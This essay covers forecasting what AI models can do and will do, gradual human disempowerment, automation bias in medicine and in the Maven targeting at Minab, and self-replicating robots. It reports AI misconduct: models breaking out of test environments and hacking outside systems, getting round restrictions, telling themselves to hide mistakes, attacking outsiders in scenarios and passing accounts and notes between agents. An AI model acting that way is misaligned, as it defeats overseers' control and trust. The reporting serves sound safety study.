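Forecasts of what AI models can do have a much better record than forecasts of what they will do. The firmest regularity concerns a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, when neither data nor model size limits the model. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described fitting a similar curve to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

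Such curves can predict some useful abilities as well as loss. OpenAI predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve in part of a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing steadily worse on one reasoning test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers can now predict success on individual tasks too. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated thousands of questions by how much they required of each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. They measured models on the same scales, then predicted whether a model would get a new question right. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, put the accuracy at about 88 per cent for well-known models such as GPT-4o. The owner of a delivery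 robot could use a method like this to predict which instructions the robot is likely to misunderstand.

Even forecasts of ability go wrong when whatever drives the trend changes. A trend from years when people did nearly all the research is a doubtful guide once AI does a lot of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed much of the increase to AI's own help with the research. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.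 METR's own range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, so Greenblatt may prove only slightly wrong.

### Forecasts of conduct

Testers can usually discover an ability by asking a model to use it, but to discover misconduct they have to create a situation in which the model could misbehave without recognising that it is being tested. UK AISI calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring ability. Its earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the models tested. That finding may be correct, but it did not indicate what a newer model would do to a software maintainer in July.

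Developers have had some success in predicting which of two models will behave worse. According to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol in its own documentation as more likely than its predecessor to get round restrictions and take unauthorised actions. AISI's simulated scenarios also found GPT-5.6 Sol to be worse, with 7 per cent compared with none for GPT-5.5.

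A ranking of models on one kind of misconduct may not hold for another, so a forecast has to specify the conduct it covers. OpenAI also looked at cases in which a model, summarising its work for its own later use, instructed itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the rates found in training as 2.15 per cent of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, about an eighth of Sol's rate. But in AISI's scenarios Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol, although it may have been treating the scenarios as fiction.

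People sometimes foresee the general kind of event but not the particular one. OpenAI has described another incident, in July 2026, in which several of its models under test got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. Thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI had been repeatedly warned to expect such incidents and that its models had regularly been breaking out of their test environments. If so, OpenAI could have foreseen the danger from its own records, without a theory of machine minds, and needed to act on those records.

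Statistics can help forecast rare misconduct. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each of a modest number of requests. They measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added requests, then extrapolated the trend. Their forecasts stayed accurate for up to 1,000 times more requests than they had tested. Insurers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method works only if later requests resemble the earlier ones, and few tests had resembled the situation of an agent with an impossible task, open internet access and another agent's leftover accounts.

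Outside review shows the limits of present methods most clearly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from misalignment in its models is low, but concedes that models' tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk.

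This was a fairly light review. It relied on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the reassurance it offers is mostly a forecast of ability, and it will stop holding as ability grows. METR's other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published two weeks later. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning.

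### What interaction between machines adds

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from agents leaving responsibility to one another. Agents in teams checked less, and when they noticed a problem they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator issue a safety specification. Group discussion and criticism of one another's work did not reliably help.

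In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (November 2026) studied four simulated settings in which users shared limited resources. The users did worse as a group when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. This can happen even if no agent misbehaves, because an agent that faithfully gets its own user a larger share leaves less for the rest.

The effects are systematic, and researchers found them by studying whole groups of machines, so neither result means that such groups are unpredictable. Both results are practical examples of Franco and Gershenson's point that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. The flash crash involved the same problem, since every program might have passed an inspection on its own.

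Interaction also changes how failures are distributed, even when the average stays the same. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on a given day and act independently, about ten will misbehave each day, and almost never more than 25. If they instead all copy the first agent to post on a shared message board, all 1,000 will misbehave on about one day in 100, and none will on the other days. The average is still ten a day, but a supervisor who has watched for a month will probably have seen no misbehaviour.

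Something like the message board already exists. AISI's agents passed accounts on to one another, and OpenAI found models in training using an internal software store to leave notes that agents in separate runs then read. Mediafax reports that the company warned this can undermine the assumption that its training and test examples are independent. Most calculations of how safe a large number of machines will be also assume independence.

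### Results that would change minds

Kaczynski held that nobody can guess how such machines would behave. People who agree with him should reconsider if forecasters can predict machines' conduct as well as OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. Before a model's release, forecasters would publish the range of rates they expected for several named kinds of misconduct, both by single agents and by groups. The rates in real use would then have to fall within those ranges over several generations of models. The evidence would be strongest if the forecasts also held in unfamiliar situations and for models that showed no sign of recognising tests.

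People who trust testing would have reason to reconsider if a model passed thorough tests and then, in ordinary use with its safeguards on, did something severe that no tester had anticipated. The AISI incident is close to such a case, but the safeguards were off and some of the tasks were set up wrongly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. That position doesn't depend on whether the people who trust testing are right.

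By the earlier calculation, ruling out a disaster rate of one in a million takes about three million accident-free runs, all in conditions like those the robot will actually meet. The count might have to restart after each update to the robot's software.

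## Whether people would hand over decisions and be unable to take them back

People can become unable to do without a machine even if it behaves exactly as forecast. Kaczynski argues that this kind of dependence could develop without machines seizing control. In his account, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines' decisions give better results, until the system is too complex for people to run and switching it off would be ruinous.

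The argument can hold even if machines' decisions don't bring better results, because people may also hand over decisions to save time or money. A system can become too complex for people either because it has grown or because they have forgotten how to run it. Whether switching the machines off would be ruinous depends on where they are used, because the consequences differ greatly between a hospital and an army.

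### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest modern version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions can't function without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't risk enraging them all. If AI did their work, the government would have less reason to care what they wanted. Strikes would also lose their force, because nobody would need the strikers.

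Their nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and tends to answer to them less. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one through decades of large oil revenues.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent people from stopping the handover of decisions to machines. A company that checks every machine decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People also stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so human experts may become scarce before the machines are ready. Some remedies would make matters worse. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make people rely on a government that no longer needed them.

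Complexity matters less in Kulveit and colleagues' version of the argument than in Kaczynski's. They also expect that people may stop understanding their economies and laws, but their main worry is that institutions would no longer need people, which could happen even in a system simple enough to understand. They see limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies and countries, the more they will want to get round it.

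Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, disputed this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson thought the story was convincing only if AI didn't do what its owners wanted or a few people took power over the rest; otherwise, people could have AI invest their money and remain rich and influential. A defender of the paper replied in *Also very rough response* that workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. People living entirely on investments would be in the pensioners' position.

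A defender of the paper also used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in His Majesty's name, although the king has almost no say over them. Another commenter replied that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to others. The history supports the objector, so the monarchy is a poor precedent for power being lost unnoticed.

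Davidson's objection is less reassuring than it seems. If AI faithfully serves a small group of owners, everyone else may lose their influence to that group. These owners would be the tiny elite in Kaczynski's other scenario.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening and organise against it, perhaps before the most capable machines arrived, and that the trend might stall, reverse or end in open conflict. Jedlička adds that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. This is a little unfair, because they do discuss regulation and cultural resistance, though mostly to explain why these might fail. Neither side can settle from theory how strong the opposition would be.

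### How much people have handed over

Delegation should show up first at AI companies, which have the best tools and strong reasons to use them. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026, and Anthropic's securities filing that October put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. These figures don't measure who decided what the code should do, and engineers still direct and review much of the work.

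Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous or too harsh. The rise is more reliable than the exact share, provided the models rated both months in the same way.

In another internal test, Anthropic looked at whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent the following April. For this kind of decision, at least, a research manager would soon have a good reason to let the machine choose.

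Anthropic could still have gone back to working without AI in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company then thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If its staff could still work as they had before, giving up AI would have left the company with more than half its speed. Losing nearly half its speed would be a serious handicap in a race, but far from suicide, Kaczynski's word for switching the machines off.

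The handicap matters because of the race. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and it wants any such pause to be verifiable. A company that would slow down only if it could check that its rivals had too is in roughly the position Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Trusting a machine too much

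People who have the final say over a decision may still leave it to the machine in practice. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't reported it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

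Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

A doctor can sensibly trust a machine that is nearly always right, and may make fewer mistakes overall by doing so. But the doctor is then a poor safeguard against the machine's mistakes. If the machine errs in 100 of 10,000 cases and the doctor catches 46 of those errors, the doctor approves the other 54.

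### Whether the skills survive

The best evidence on lost skill comes from doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared adenoma detection rates in examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

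The rate at which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the study was observational and did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the rate may have been falling anyway.

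A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

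| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. A modest loss is still possible, because the trial was small and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

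The results may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, which suggests a habit of looking less. People can probably unlearn such a habit more easily than relearn a forgotten skill.

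All these doctors had learned to examine patients before they took part, so neither study shows how well a doctor trained entirely with AI would manage without it. That question matters more for the long-term version of the argument. A profession can recover from bad habits within months, but if it has stopped training people to work without AI, recovery may take as long as a medical education.

### Maven and the school at Minab

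People who oversee machines have much less time in war. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and proposes targets to American commanders, who decide what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

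The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds. That exaggerates the rush, because many people can check targets at once and the military had listed many fixed sites long before the war. Still, at four hours per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 people a full eight-hour shift.

On that first day, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. The site had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

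The head of US Central Command said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public knows them only through officials who spoke to reporters. These officials said the causes included outdated intelligence, too little time for checks and excessive reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to detect old or conflicting intelligence.

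Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the published accounts do not show that an AI system chose the school on its own. The former officials and others interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Albergotti adds that a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, might have prevented the strike.

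These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others may have failed to catch it because they thought the software would. Palantir's denial supports this reading, since the company says finding bad intelligence was not its job. If the officials are right, Minab is a case of automation bias in which the software worked as designed, but its users expected it to make a check that nobody made.

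The failure did not lead the Pentagon to use less AI. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Palantir later developed tools to recheck intelligence and flag information that might rule out a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want more automation, such as comparing targets with public maps. Such checks are sensible because software is good at finding a note stored in the wrong database. They also fit Kaczynski's account of dependence, in which people respond to each problem by giving machines more to do.

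The case fits his account less well on the quality of the results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that it had made strikes safer. Other changes in the campaign could also explain the rise. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The Pentagon seems to have handed over work because machines did it faster, without first establishing that they did it better.

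### Whether people could take the decisions back

One reply is that people can hand over a few decisions and take them back if things go wrong, as the Norwegian doctors did. This was easy because the doctors still had the skill and their clinics did not depend on work that only the software could do.

Growth can make it very expensive to take decisions back from a machine. An office with 20 inspectors who each check ten cases a day can handle 200. If software lets the office approve 2,000 a day and customers come to rely on that, returning to manual checks would mean hiring 180 more inspectors or turning away nine cases in ten, even if the original inspectors had forgotten nothing. Decisions are therefore easiest to take back before an organisation grows to depend on the machine, which is also when people have the least reason to worry.

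Another reply is that people remain legally responsible whatever tools they use. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that governments must investigate violations of the laws of war, prosecute where appropriate and compensate victims. But investigators need records to do this. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. In March more than 120 members of the House of Representatives asked whether a person had verified the Minab target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). More than eight months later, the Pentagon had published no findings that answered their question.

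Even with good records, punishing an officer for a bad decision doesn't give the next officer more time to decide. Liability preserves human oversight only if it leads an organisation to hire more people to check decisions or to make them more slowly. That is more likely when victims can sue the organisation than when they live in a country it is bombing. Rules that directly require human control might do more, but only if the person in control has time to exercise it.

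People also already depend on systems that nobody understands as a whole. No one could explain every step that brings coffee to a café, from the farm to the shipping software, yet that doesn't make customers powerless. This suggests that complexity alone doesn't mean a loss of control. But somebody understands each part of the coffee trade, and those people need wages and can refuse to work. If machines ran the entire trade, people might have much less influence over it, even if it were no more complex.

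Some sectors could stop using AI much more easily than others. Doctors could immediately go back to doing bowel examinations without it. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors did no better with AI, so the main loss would be that less experienced doctors would find fewer polyps. Software companies could go back to writing code by hand as long as they still employed people who knew how, but they would produce much less.

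Financial firms can't make thousands of trades a second by hand, so returning these decisions to people would slow markets. Most investors could accept large sales that take hours, like an earlier, partly manual sale by the seller in the 2010 flash crash. Armies could choose targets without AI, as they did in earlier wars, but would probably hit fewer each day. If Feldstein is right, that would hurt them less than commanders fear, although an army facing an enemy that still used AI might not want to take the risk.

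People can take back some of the decisions that machines make in electricity networks. The relays that disconnect a faulty line act within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to replace them, but they follow rules that engineers understand. People can take back slower decisions if the utility has kept the staff and the manual switches. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A utility that had dismissed those crews could not have restored power that way.

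These are the costs if only one sector at a time goes back to human decisions. If hospitals, software companies and armies all used the same AI model and its maker had to withdraw it, they would all need skilled people at once, and some would compete for the same ones. For now, machines also depend on people to mine their metals, make their chips and maintain their power stations. People would lose that leverage only if machines could do the physical work as well.

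## How much of themselves machines can now build

Machines that did all the physical work would also have to make their own replacements. Nobody has built a machine or a factory that can do this without people. Some robots can assemble copies of themselves from ready-made pieces, and some machines can make many of their own parts, but no working machine makes its parts and then assembles them into a copy. The logic of self-replication has been clear since 1948, but the engineering is much less advanced.

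### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must also describe itself, then describe that description, and so on forever. A list can't contain a full copy of itself and anything else, because it would have to be longer than itself.

John von Neumann found a way round this, which he explained in *The general and logical theory of automata*, a lecture from 1948. He imagined a machine in a reservoir where parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. It has four components:

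1. The constructor builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts from the reservoir.
2. The copier duplicates any description it receives, without carrying it out.
3. The controller runs the constructor and the copier in the right order.
4. The description specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

To replicate the machine, the controller feeds the description to the constructor, which builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The controller then feeds the description to the copier, which makes a duplicate. It inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine, which has all four components and can replicate in the same way.

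The regress never starts because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as data. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it whatever it contains, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. A sentence can work in the same way:

*Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"*

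Anyone who does this to the quoted words ends up with the whole sentence again.

A self-replicating machine must use its description in two ways, as instructions to follow and as something to copy. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) points out that a constructor given its own description will build another constructor, but the new one has no description and so can't build a third. A machine that only copies will produce more descriptions but never another machine. Living cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) notes that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

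Von Neumann also considered what would happen if the description changed. An error in the part that specifies the machine itself would usually stop it from replicating. But the description could also specify a useful product that the machine makes along with each copy. An error in that part would change the product without stopping replication, and every descendant would inherit the change. The machines could therefore keep multiplying long after they had stopped making what their designers wanted.

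The theory shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not that anyone can build a self-replicating machine. Von Neumann worked out a detailed design only for an imaginary world, a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. The machine and its description would together have filled about 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the field. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until the 1990s.

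Being able to compute anything is not enough for self-replication either. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová designed a simulated world in which a machine can carry out any computation but can't replicate, because its computing elements halt whenever they meet one another or enter one another's territory. The real world does allow replication, as bacteria show, but the result is still a reason to doubt Joy's view that only a small step separates an intelligent robot from a robot species.

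### What a physical machine has to add

Von Neumann's machines on the grid made new parts out of nothing and used no energy. *The Next Evolution*, another chapter by Taylor and Dorin, distinguishes two kinds of closure that a physical machine would need. A machine has closure of parts if it can make every component it contains, and closure of materials if it can also collect all the raw materials from its surroundings. A 3D printer that could print all its own components from bought plastic and metal powder would have closure of parts but not closure of materials. Taylor and Dorin call a general-purpose manufacturing machine with full closure of materials "a distant dream".

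Energy is another problem, and it gets worse with size. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", solar-powered machines that would make copies of themselves from air, water and soil. He realised that the energy needed to build a machine grows with its mass, while the sunlight it can catch grows only with its surface. A machine twice as long, wide and high has eight times the mass but only four times the surface, so each kilogram gets half as much power. Moore therefore wanted his machines to be small or very thin. He thought the first might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or several decades if it did not, but seventy years later nobody has built one.

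Control is also harder in the physical world than on the grid, where every square is exactly where the description puts it. A real part may be dirty, slightly the wrong size or facing the wrong way, and machines also have to repair themselves and clear away those that no longer work. Taylor and Dorin doubt that a designer could foresee every situation. They think it would be easier to let machines learn or evolve, but either would make their later behaviour harder to predict.

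An engineer can avoid most of these problems by supplying more complicated parts. Von Neumann warned that if the parts are too large and do too much, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that copied itself by plugging a finished left half into a finished right half would have done almost nothing. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, used the word *Rahmen* (frame) for everything outside the machine that it needs to replicate. The most important thing to check in any demonstration is how much of the work the frame has already done.

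### Robots that assemble copies

The geneticist Lionel Penrose built the simplest demonstration of self-replication in the 1950s, from wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B. He put them in a channel too narrow for them to pass one another and shook it. Freitas and Merkle explain that single blocks never joined by themselves, but when Penrose added a pair already hooked together, its collisions tilted loose blocks so that they hooked together in the same way. An AB pair produced more AB pairs, and a BA pair more BA pairs. A pair passes on only the arrangement of its two blocks, and the shaking supplies all the energy.

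Half a century later, Viktor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University did something similar with robots. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the university's news release, describes cubes about ten centimetres across, with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube is cut along a diagonal so that its halves can swivel. A stack of four bends over, picks up new cubes from "feeding stations" and piles them into a second stack. The unfinished copy has to help, because a robot can't reach over another of its own height. One copy takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Nobody steered the robot, but experimenters kept the feeding stations full and the table supplied the power. *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2007) later reported two physical versions that each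 reached two generations.

Every cube already contained the complete program for replication, so these robots never had to copy their own description. Under a test Doubrovinski proposes for machines on a grid, a change to the code of a machine that really reproduces itself should appear in its offspring. If someone had altered the program in one Cornell robot, its copy would still have had the old program, which the experimenters had loaded into the new cubes beforehand. This limits what the experiment shows about self-replication, but it is reassuring about safety, because a robot of this kind can't pass an error in its program on to its copies.

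Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to make the supplied parts simpler. One of their early robots, which Freitas and Merkle describe, followed painted lines across a two-by-three-metre surface and joined a controller, two treads and a gripper, which the experimenters had placed in known positions. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, then built a robot that assembled six simpler subsystems into a working replica. They also proposed a way to score self-replicating robots by counting the active elements in each piece and the connections between pieces. A robot scores higher when the whole is much more complex than any single part.

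Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues, who had built the first xenobots, announced that the clumps could replicate. *Team builds first living robots that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) shows C-shaped clumps pushing loose stem cells into piles as they move. According to Solar Daily, they can gather hundreds of cells, and a large enough pile matures into a new clump. The process died out after a few generations. The experimenters supplied the cells, and each cell is far more complex than a Cornell cube because it has its own metabolism and a frog's genome. Xenobots are therefore weak evidence about what a machine of metal and silicon could do.

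Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory published a project called Robot Metabolism in 2025. Its bar-shaped robots joined together with magnets and grew by adding more bars. One robot picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill. These robots grew but did not replicate. Replication followed in October 2026. In *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a three-module robot, the "trilobite", and a five-module robot, the "seal", each made one copy of itself. The parent collected loose modules one at a time, the modules folded into a new robot while still attached, and the two robots then pulled apart.

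A person steered the robot throughout the collection, watching it and sending one command at a time to step forward, turn left or turn right. They also judged by eye whether each module had attached. Only the folding and separation ran from a program. The copy has everything it would need to collect modules itself, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether it can.

| Demonstration | What people supplied | Who or what steered | Generations of copies |
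|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1957–59 | shaped wooden blocks, shaking | nobody | no fixed limit while loose blocks last |
| Cornell cubes, 2005–07 | motorised cubes with the program installed, power | the robot | two |
| Lee and Chirikjian, 2007 | six subsystems in a partly prepared setting | the robot | one |
| Xenobots, 2021 | living frog cells | nobody | a few |
| Robotic Budding, 2026 | modules with motors, chips, batteries and magnets | a human operator | one |

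The robots of 2026 were less autonomous than the Cornell robots of 2005, which copied themselves without a driver. But the newer robots depended less on their surroundings, because they carried their own batteries and collected scattered modules, while the Cornell robots took power from the table and cubes from fixed stations. Research has progressed slowly over those 21 years, and few laboratories have worked on the problem.

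Zhang and colleagues report a single success for each shape, which is too few to show how reliable the process is. Reliability matters a great deal over several generations. To make a copy, the seal has to attach five modules and then separate. If each of these six steps worked 95 per cent of the time, and the seal couldn't retry, it would complete a copy about 74 per cent of the time. Ten generations in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed less than 5 per cent of the time.

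None of these robots made any parts. A new seal contains ten motors, five microcontrollers, five batteries and fifty neodymium magnets, all made in factories. The robot only brought five finished objects together.

### Machines that make parts

A RepRap is a 3D printer that prints parts for another RepRap, and enthusiasts have used them to make many generations of printers. But people buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine, so it is an autoproductive system in Phoenix and Drexler's sense. RepRap's *RepRec Pick & Place Robots* proposes a robot, made from thumb-sized printed parts, that would reduce the human work in each cycle. The project's website lists it as a concept.

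Motors are a more serious obstacle than plastic brackets, because a robot can't move without them. *Towards cyclic fabrication systems* (Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, 2009) describes an electric motor made largely from raw materials and a robot arm designed to assemble modules of the kind it was made from. These were separate experiments, and combining them into a system that made all or most of its own components was still only a plan. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) likewise treats printing a motor from basic materials as the key to a self-replicating machine for the Moon.

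Self-replicating factories are often proposed for the Moon because a factory there would have to make its own spare parts. In 1980 a NASA team led by Richard Laing designed one that would run on sunlight and lunar soil. Robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements from it, and other sections would turn these into parts and assemble a second factory. Unlike the Cornell cubes, this design covered every step from raw materials to finished copy. The team assumed that the factory could copy itself in one year, but it was never built, so nobody has tested that assumption.

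NASA did not take the project forward. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* says that by 2003 nobody had made a large-scale attempt even to demonstrate the technology. *More Recent Developments*, also by Taylor and Dorin, describes a more gradual approach that Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed in 2013. People on Earth would operate a first set of machines that could make only some of their own parts, and each round of equipment would make a larger share of the next. This is probably a better plan than designing for full closure from the start, because the early machines would be useful even if the later ones never worked.

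Laing's team also thought that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. If that is right, high closure and autonomy would tend to occur together. Freitas and Merkle disagree, and think designers can make replicators that cannot evolve, with people controlling the instructions or the supply of materials.

Engineers have since made progress on the separate pieces. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that 3D printers could not yet produce a whole robot unaided, with its electronics, motors and power source, but that work toward this was progressing quickly. They quote Ellery's view that there appear to be "no fundamental hurdles". That may well be true, but an engineering problem can take decades to solve even when no law of nature prevents it, as Moore's living plants show.

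### Robots on robot production lines

Companies have a simpler reason to put robots on robot production lines, which is to save labour. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which opened on 12 September 2026, has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. At the planned rate of one every ten minutes, the plant could build 10,000 robots in about 208 eight-hour shifts, so it wouldn't need to run at night to meet the annual target. MixNews cautions that the plant has only just started and has yet to show that it can keep up this rate.

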